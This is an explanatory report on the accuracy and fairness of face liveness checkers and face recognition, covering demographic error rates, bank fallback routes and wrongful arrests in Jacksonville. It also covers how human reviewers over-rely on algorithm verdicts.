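Darker skin reflects 30 to 50% less light than lighter skin under standard lighting, according to research cited by Ntung, Tuyisenge and Ndibwile (2026) in *Architectural Bias in Face Presentation Attack Detection*. A camera may therefore record less of the fine texture that many checkers rely on. Gaps in the training data are another likely cause of genuine people being rejected. To test this, they trained three checkers on African and East Asian faces and tested them on Central Asian faces, which were absent from the training data. One checker was ResNet18, a convolutional network, which builds up its result from small local patterns. The other two were transformers, which compare patches across the whole image.

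| Model | BPCER, African | BPCER, East Asian | BPCER, Central Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.38% | 0.18% | 10.44% |
| DeiT-S | 0.73% | 0.47% | 2.89% |
| ViT-Tiny, no earlier training | 1.45% | 0.81% | 2.04% |

Of the three models, ResNet18 performed best on familiar groups but by far the worst on the unfamiliar one. Ntung and colleagues suggest that transformers depend less on local skin texture.

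However, much of the gap may come from the threshold. In the Central Asian test, ResNet18 missed no attacks and had an equal error rate of only 1.90%. A more lenient threshold would have reduced the rejections from 10.44% to 1.90%, but ResNet18 would then have missed 1.90% of the attacks. An operator could adjust the threshold before launch, using genuine images of the people it serves.

The study is preliminary and uses a single dataset, and its numbers are hard to reconcile. The published counts imply about 30,000 genuine Central Asian images, a third of the collection, although the dataset reportedly has three attack recordings for every genuine one. If some of the images counted as genuine were attacks, the 10.44% is wrong. The researchers also adjusted contrast and brightness more strongly for African faces than for others, which a bank could do only by knowing or guessing its customers'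 ethnicity.

Complete systems can reject a large share of genuine people. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results from 3,991 people whom the US General Services Administration recruited. Participants photographed their identity cards and faces with their own phones, using five commercial products in random order. The best product rejected 10.5% of them, three others rejected between 14.3% and 15.8%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. Participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to try again after a rejection.

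To decide whether a product treated groups equally, the researchers resampled the participants 1,000 times and recorded the largest chance deviation in any group's rejection rate. They used these deviations to calculate one margin for each product. Two products stayed within their margins for every group. One rejected Black participants and those with the darkest skin more often than its margin allowed, and another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants less often than its margin allowed. The margins were so wide that a product with an average rejection rate of 14.3% and a margin of 7.9 points could have rejected 22% of one group and still counted as equitable.

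These rejections could have come from the photo capture, the document check, the matcher or the checker. GSA planned to find out which step caused the most rejections. Until those results exist, the 10.5% is a reason for concern about the whole process but weak evidence about the checker alone.

The New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs' *Identity Check Bias Evaluation Test Report* gives a BPCER of 0% for both Māori and non-Māori among 148 volunteers. Even if each volunteer is an independent trial, the true rate could be as high as 2% overall, and higher for either group alone because each is smaller.

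Comparable evidence on morph detectors is scarce. A differential detector can wrongly flag an old passport photo as a morph, so it probably rejects genuine people more often when their appearance has changed a lot since the photo was taken. To check for this, testers would need to report results by the age of the document photo as well as by ethnicity and sex.

### Phones and cameras

Cameras may cause some of the differences in error rates between people. Government Executive (2023) reports that a DHS official attributed errors in an earlier test mainly to cameras, which had difficulty calibrating for dark skin and, less often, for extremely light skin. The official was discussing face recognition, but a checker that receives the same badly exposed picture has the same problem.

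ID R&D's results on the iPhone 14 showed that the phone model can matter even when the checker is good. An unsuitable phone will keep causing rejections until the customer replaces it, which she may not be able to afford. GSA planned to examine whether people with newer or more expensive phones had fewer false rejections.

A bank can easily compare rejection rates between phone models, because its app already records the model. It does not need to ask customers about their ethnicity or health. If one phone model has five times the usual rate, the bank can test the checker on that phone with staff volunteers. This will not reveal every unfair difference, but it costs little and helps find problems the developer can correct.

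### Age, disability and covered faces

The first DHS test involved 660 people. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, the six active systems accepted between 41% and 94% of genuine users, with a median of 85%. Their error rate was 9% for people aged 18 to 45 and 20% for those aged 46 and over.

Passive systems did better. At least half of them rejected no genuine users, although the worst accepted only 62%. DHS found their performance consistent across demographic groups, according to Biometric Update's *Paravision scores leading combined error rate in DHS S&T’s liveness detection demo*. Paravision reports that some active systems in the later DHS test had higher error rates among older users. Paravision was promoting a passive product, but the finding matches the earlier test. Older users may find it harder to follow prompts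 or hold the phone at the right distance. If so, clearer instructions could reduce the difference.

A low rejection rate can also result from a lenient threshold. Biometric Update reports that 8 of the 12 passive systems in the later test met the DHS limit on rejecting genuine users, but only one met the limit on missed attacks.

Neither NIST nor Fatima and colleagues broke down their results by disability, but the tasks set by active checkers are likely to cause problems for some disabled people. A person with a stiff neck may be unable to turn her head far enough, and a blind person may be unable to centre his face in an oval on the screen. Facial paralysis can prevent someone from blinking or smiling on request. People who can't do the task will fail every attempt, so they need another option before their first attempt.

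Face coverings create a different problem because some checkers are designed to treat them as attacks. In NIST's evasion test, six algorithms missed fewer than 1.5% of ordinary surgical and fabric masks. An algorithm that does well on this test will flag nearly everyone who wears a mask for medical reasons. Flagging them may be right at a watchlist camera, but at a login screen the software should ask users to uncover their faces. Users who cannot or will not do so, for health or religious reasons, need another way to log in.

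### Slow checks and missing answers

Checks also delay every genuine user, and the total delay can exceed the time lost to false alarms. Paravision reports that active systems in the first DHS test took 32 seconds on average, and passive ones about one second. Over 100,000 sessions, the extra 31 seconds add up to about 860 hours. If each of the 999 people whom the bank's checker wrongly flagged lost ten minutes, the total would be 167 hours.

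Passive software can also be slow. Ngan and colleagues measured median times from about 17 milliseconds to 10.6 seconds per image on a server. Checking 100,000 images would take about half an hour of computing with the fastest algorithm and 294 hours with the slowest. To check that many in a day, the slowest would need at least 13 such servers, and more at busy times. It would also miss the DHS benchmark for passive systems, which is less than 5 seconds according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*.

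When a result arrives too late or the software cannot process an image, the operator has to decide whether to let the person through, refuse them or send them to another route.

Whether an operator accepts or rejects images that an algorithm fails to process can greatly change how secure a product appears. One algorithm from the British vendor iProov failed to process 1.6% of genuine images and 10.2% of type 1 attacks. Because NIST counted failures as detected attacks, the algorithm ranked first on type 1 attacks when it could miss at most 1% of them, and it flagged 6.9% of genuine images. If an operator let failures through, the algorithm would miss at least 10.2% of those attacks.

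The table shows the effect of failures alone in 100,000 sessions with 100 type 1 attacks. It includes one of Yoti's two algorithms, which were the slowest in the test and failed on about 39% of genuine images. The last row assumes a second route that wrongly accepts 30% of attackers.

| When the checker fails | iProov: genuine people affected | iProov: attacks let in | Yoti: genuine people affected | Yoti: attacks let in |
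|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let the person through | 0 | 10 | 0 | 47 |
| Refuse | 1,598 refused | 0 | 38,761 refused | 0 |
| Send to another route | 1,598 delayed | 3 | 38,761 delayed | 14 |

Most of the 82 algorithms processed nearly every genuine image, so these are extreme cases. The algorithms were also prototypes running on stored pictures, whereas a live app could ask for a better picture.

A failure to process an image is weak evidence of an attack. iProov's algorithm failed to process attack images about six times as often as genuine ones, but for Yoti's the ratio was only 1.2. Even with iProov's algorithm, genuine people would account for more than 99% of the failures at this bank. It is sensible to ask for a new picture first, and to offer another route if that fails too.

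A timeout usually means a server is busy or a connection is poor, and it is not evidence about the face. The system should repeat the check without counting the timeout as one of the user's attempts. It should not let the user through after a timeout, because an attacker could then avoid the check by slowing down the connection.

### When the other route is weaker

Suppose the bank sends rejected customers to a call centre, which asks for a date of birth and some recent payments. If the checker passes a share a of attacks and the call centre wrongly accepts a share f of the attackers it deals with, the overall success rate for attackers who try both is

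a + (1 − a)f.

With a at 5% and f at 30%, this comes to 33.5%. A checker that passed only 1% of attacks would reduce it to 30.7%. Training the call centre to accept only 10% of attackers, while keeping the original checker, would reduce it to 14.5%. If anyone can ring the call centre without trying the face check first, an attacker can skip the checker.

The bank cannot solve this by closing the other route, because some customers will never pass the face check. It could offer them a different kind of checker instead. A customer who cannot follow an active checker's prompts might pass a passive one. If a pass from either is enough, the share of attacks that get through is

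a + b − P,

where b is the second checker's miss rate and P is the share of attacks that both miss. For two checkers that each miss 5%, the result lies between 5% and 10%, far below the 33.5% with the call centre. Shared mistakes, which weaken a system that requires both passes, do no extra harm here, since an attack that passes both checkers would have got in with only one.

The second checker does not help a customer whose camera is too poor for both checkers. She could borrow a better phone or go to a branch, where staff can compare her face with her identity document. A visit is also a serious obstacle for an attacker, who would have to appear in person. In the earlier example, about 500 of 99,900 genuine customers failed every attempt, and a bank with many branches could handle that number. An online bank would have to pay someone else, such as a post office, to see them, and a customer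 who lives far from one would still face much more inconvenience than the average BPCER indicates.

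## What a passed check does not prove

Staff can go on misunderstanding what a pass means because nobody has a reason to complain when an image passes, whereas a genuine customer whom the checker rejects will usually complain.

Someone who acts on a face image may rely on four separate claims: that nobody altered the image, that a live person was in front of the camera, that the face matches the record, and that this person did the thing in question or is entitled to do it. The table shows how each claim is tested.

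| Claim | What tests it | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered the image | Morph, deepfake and alteration detectors | Who supplied the image, and when |
| A live person was in front of the camera | Presentation attack checker and source check | Who that person was |
| The face matches the record | Matcher | Whether the record is right, and whether the person was there |
| This person did the thing, or is entitled to do it | Other evidence, such as account records | Depends on the evidence |

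Face models do not test whether a payment is legitimate. Suppose a fraudster calls Anna, pretends to work for her bank, and persuades her to approve a transfer by scanning her face on her own phone. The image is unaltered, it shows a live person, and it matches Anna, but the payment is still fraudulent.

### Certificates that cover one kind of attack

Buyers can also assume a certificate covers more than it does. Haider imagines a small credit union whose new applicant turns their head when asked and passes the liveness check, but the video was fed straight into the system by software. The credit union's checker might well have been certified, but only against presentation attacks, in which a fake such as a photo or mask is shown to the camera.

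Suppose attackers make 600 presentation attacks, using prints, screens and masks, and 400 injection attacks. If the certified checker misses 1% of the presentation attacks, 6 get through. If nobody has tested the product against injection, between 0 and 400 of the injection attacks may also get through, so the overall miss rate could be anywhere from 0.6% to 40.6%. A buyer who applied the certified 1% to all 1,000 attempts would expect 10 successful attacks.

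The word "liveness" is easy to misread, because most people would take it to mean that a real person was in front of a real camera. Haider advises buyers to ask whether the product detects injection separately, and to ask again if the vendor's answer mentions only liveness or anti-spoofing. Even if the vendor says yes, the product may not detect every kind of injection. For example, a product that recognises virtual cameras may not notice images sent directly to the provider's server.

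### The Jacksonville arrest

In May 2025, sheriff's deputies in Jacksonville, Florida, arrested an innocent man, a supermarket assistant manager, for soliciting a child online. The Florida Trib, a news site, published an investigation of the case on 28 September 2026, and WUSF also ran it as *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026). The Trib calls the man Nick and withholds his surname.

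An undercover officer was posing as a 13-year-old girl on the dating app Skout. On 14 May, a man using the name Steven sent the officer explicit messages and two photographs of a man with dark brown hair. A search on the photographs led investigators to Nick, and deputies arrested him six days after the conversation ended. According to the investigation, the sender was another Jacksonville man, who had red hair and had pleaded guilty to the same offence in 2019. He had copied the photographs from Nick's Facebook page, according to Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*.

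Nick recalled investigators telling him they had used face recognition. The sheriff's office did not answer the Trib's questions, so his memory is the main public evidence that they did. In a follow-up on 23 October, *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn’t on list of unreliable cops*, Webster-Bass (2026) also blames over-reliance on face recognition and says the lead officer did not act dishonestly.

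If these reports are right, the photographs were authentic and the match was correct, so a morph or deepfake detector would have had nothing to find. A presentation attack checker would probably have passed the photographs too, because they showed a real man and not a print or a mask. The mistake was to assume that Nick had sent the photographs because they showed his face.

Better models would hardly have reduced this risk. If a share s of such offenders send pictures of someone else, and the matcher names the person in the picture correctly with probability m, the person it names is the sender in about

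m(1 − s)

of cases. With s at 20% and m at 99%, this is 79.2%. A perfect matcher would raise it only to 80%. An image checker might catch offenders who send generated faces, but it would pass stolen photographs. It could even do harm if an officer read "image genuine" as further evidence against the man in the picture.

According to the Trib, data from the Skout account would have led police to the person who really sent the messages. In 2018, investigators had identified the same man from his phone number as well as his pictures. The photographs also did not match the account's profile picture, so at least one of the two showed somebody other than the user. A matcher could have helped if investigators had compared the photographs with the profile picture as well as with the database.

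### When the match is wrong

In two other Jacksonville cases, the match itself was wrong. In April 2025 a man bought a car from someone he met in a supermarket car park, then learned it was stolen. Investigators ran an image of the seller's face from surveillance video through face recognition software, which returned Jalil Richardson with a score of 85%. The buyer and his brother each picked Richardson from a set of photographs.

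Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* reports that the State Attorney's Office considered the match and the two identifications enough for probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. Richardson's timesheets later showed he had been at work in North Carolina. He spent 33 days in jail there and another 53 in Jacksonville, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026).

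An image checker would presumably have passed the surveillance video, which showed the real seller. The 85% was a similarity score, not the probability that the seller was Richardson. Jacksonville investigators have access to a Florida database with about 15 million police photographs and 25 million driving licence photographs. If the threshold wrongly matches one in a million pairs of photographs of different people, a search of all 40 million would return about 40 pictures of other people.

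The identifications may not be separate evidence. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argues that a false match contaminates any lineup that follows. The software selects a person because he resembles the offender, and police then choose the other faces because they resemble him, not the offender. An innocent man may therefore look more like the offender than anyone else in the lineup. The sheriff's office, however, pointed out that both witnesses had spent about 30 minutes with the seller.

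A second identification adds less evidence when an innocent suspect would be a look-alike, as an invented example with two witnesses shows. Suppose each witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time and an innocent one 5% of the time. Each pick multiplies the odds of guilt by 12, so two independent picks multiply them by 144. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, the probability of guilt rises to 99.3%. Now suppose the innocent suspect is a look-alike, whom each witness picks 40% of the time. Each pick then multiplies the odds by only 1.5, two picks multiply them by 2.25, and the probability of guilt rises to 69%. Even 69% may be too high, because the calculation assumes that the witnesses err independently, and the same resemblance could mislead both.

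The ACLU made this argument in a lawsuit for Robert Dillon. Police arrested him over an attempt to lure a child in Jacksonville Beach, although he lived about 300 miles away. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that the warrant rested partly on a false match and a lineup tainted by that match. These are one side's claims, not a court's findings.

The ACLU has identified at least 15 people arrested by US police since 2019 because of false matches. Counts like this can miss cases like Nick's, in which the software found the right face. The State Attorney's Office told Action News Jax that it knew of two cases, Richardson's and Dillon's, in which the sheriff's use of face recognition had helped produce the wrong suspect. By then prosecutors had dropped the charges against Nick.

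### How a verdict shifts human judgement

Operators often rely on a person to catch such errors, but a result on the screen can change how that person judges the faces. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) measured this effect in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*. They gave 376 volunteers a paper test with 12 pairs of faces, and the volunteers rated each pair from −3 (certainly different people) to +3 (certainly the same person). One group saw only the faces. Two other groups also saw a label on each pair, "same person" or "different people". The researchers told one of these groups that the labels came from a computer and the other that they came from a human. Within each labelled group, half of the volunteers saw a given pair labelled "same person" and half saw it labelled "different people", regardless of the right answer.

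The labels shifted ratings by a full step on the seven-point scale, excluding 33 volunteers who misjudged pairs of celebrities. Volunteers said they trusted computers more than humans to identify people, but the two kinds of label had the same effect. An operator therefore can't find out how much reviewers depend on the software just by asking how much they trust it.

Volunteers who saw labels were just as good at telling same-person pairs from different-person pairs, but the labels shifted their threshold for calling two faces the same person. This counts against earlier researchers' suggestion that labels distract people from the faces, which should have made the volunteers worse at telling the pairs apart. Suppose a reviewer's impressions of different-person and same-person pairs follow two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. With the threshold halfway between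 the centres, the reviewer misjudges 16% of each kind of pair. If a "same person" label lowers the threshold by half a standard deviation, the reviewer accepts 31% of different-person pairs and rejects 7% of same-person pairs.

The labels in that study did not come from a real algorithm. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) used results from a real research system. It was right on all 160 pairs in the study, only 16 of which showed different people. They told participants that the system was over 99.9% accurate on similar tests. Each participant rated a pair, saw the system's result and rated the pair again. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, and another of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

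The two groups were equally accurate. Those who saw only the verdict became more likely to answer "match" and were overconfident on difficult pairs. Nobody reached 100%, although anyone who copied the system's answers would have.

Reviewers can rely on an algorithm both too much and too little. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* summarises five earlier experiments by Carragher and Hancock, in which people did better with help from an algorithm that was more than 90% accurate, but still did worse than the algorithm alone. They missed some of its errors and overturned some of its correct decisions.

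Software influences people's face-matching decisions more when conditions are harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found a larger effect when the people pictured wore masks. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* reports that people rely more on automation when rushed, which matters at a border gate, where officers have only seconds for each traveller.

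All these experiments used verdicts about identity. None measured whether a second verdict, such as "image genuine", makes people trust a match more, so they don't show how much over-trust a checker causes. Researchers could adapt the design of Howard and colleagues by showing some reviewers no result, some "match", and some "match, image genuine". Comparing the last two groups would show the checker's effect. Researchers could also ask reviewers how likely it is that the person in the picture committed an offence, which no face model can determine.

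### How well people detect mismatches and fakes

People are poor at matching unfamiliar faces even without a misleading label. Mueller and colleagues put average accuracy at 70 to 80% in many tests. They cite studies in which passport officers, notaries and supermarket cashiers did no better than untrained people, although German passport officers did better in another study. In a study cited by Howard and colleagues, people who compared a face with eight candidates selected by an algorithm were right less than 70% of the time. Police investigators face much the same task when they examine the best candidates from a search.

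Rare mismatches are especially easy to miss. In one experiment described by Mueller and colleagues, people missed about 25% of different-person pairs when such pairs made up half of the test, and nearly 50% when they made up a tenth. At most gates, impostors make up far less than a tenth of the people checked.

Suppose a matcher wrongly accepts one impostor in 1,000, and a reviewer who checks its results misses half of all mismatches. Together they would accept one in 2,000 if their errors were independent. The real gain is probably smaller, because a reviewer, whether a person or a second model, can share the matcher's weaknesses. Carragher and Hancock found that people tend to have trouble with the same image pairs as the algorithm.

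These tests used pictures of two different people. A morph contains part of the face of the person presenting it, so reviewers should find it harder to detect. Haider calls it unfair and unreliable to ask staff to detect deepfakes by eye. His advice is sensible, but he gives no error rates. Super-recognizers might do better at both tasks. On difficult pairs, however, they need a closer likeness than other people do before they accept a match. Part of their success against impostors may therefore come from being stricter, which would also cause more honest travellers to fail.

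### Procedures for reviewers

One proposed remedy is for reviewers to decide before they see the software's result. Every participant in the study by Mueller and colleagues did so, and the software's verdict alone still shifted their second answers. No group saw the result first, so the study cannot show whether deciding first reduced the shift. But the procedure also lets an operator record both answers and count how often the software changed a reviewer's mind and how often the change was right.

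The evidence is somewhat better for showing reviewers the score instead of only a verdict. Seeing the score did not make participants more accurate, but it avoided the shift towards "match". The score also lets reviewers see when a pair is close to the threshold and needs more care. They should learn what it means, or they may read 85% as a probability.

A system that runs several models should report each model's result separately. For the photographs in Nick's case, the report might have read as follows.

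| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did anyone alter or generate the photographs? | No signs found |
| Did a live person take them during the chat? | Not tested |
| Does the face match the database photograph? | Above the threshold |
| Did the man in the photographs send the messages? | No evidence |

The experiments did not test reports of this kind. A single word such as "verified" would hide the two gaps, whereas the table shows what investigators still have to find out. But a hurried officer could ignore the last line.

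Haider recommends that bank staff follow a short script. They check whether the provider flagged the device or camera and whether the applicant's details fit together. They then decide whether to ask for a new recording on another device, call a separately verified phone number, or ask the applicant to come to a branch. He also says the system should give the reason for a warning so that reviewers don't have to guess. He offers no data on how well this works. The script's main strength is that most of its steps bring in new information, unlike a second look at the same video. He also suggests low limits on new accounts and a further check before the first large transfer, which would reduce the loss if the reviewer is wrong.

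### Independent evidence before serious action

An arrest needs more than a careful review of the image. After Detroit police arrested Robert Williams on a false match in 2020, a court settlement in 2024 changed the city's rules. Under the new rules, described in Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, detectives may not build a lineup on a face recognition lead alone, or request an arrest warrant based only on a lead and the resulting identification. They must document independent, reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review it.

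The article, an opinion piece, proposes testing a case by removing the algorithm's suggested name from the file and seeing what evidence still connects the person to the offence. In Richardson's case, the two identifications would remain in the file, but the witnesses saw his picture only because the software had suggested him. In Nick's case, the Trib found no sign in the court documents of any investigation before the arrest beyond confirming that he was the man in the photographs.

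Western Australia's police also forbid officers to arrest someone on a live alert alone. They reported eight incorrect alerts among more than 905,000 scanned faces, or 0.0009%. But an officer who receives an alert needs to know what share of alerts are wrong, which was eight of 209, or 3.8%.

Eurasia Review does not report whether Detroit's rules have reduced wrongful arrests, and the Jacksonville cases give reason to doubt that a written rule is enough. Under the Florida database's terms, a search result was already considered a lead, not probable cause. The Jacksonville sheriff had said much the same in public about Dillon's case. A judge still signed the warrant for Nick's arrest, and prosecutors pursued the charges. Their reviews of the same thin file added no evidence. Detroit's requirement to document independent evidence is more promising, because a supervisor can see when that evidence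 is missing from the file.

The evidence must also be relevant to the claim being checked. Nick's manager pointed him out to the deputies when they arrived at the shop. If the deputies had also shown the manager the two photographs, he could have confirmed that both were of Nick. That would have been independent evidence of the match, but the investigators needed records from the Skout account to show who sent the messages.
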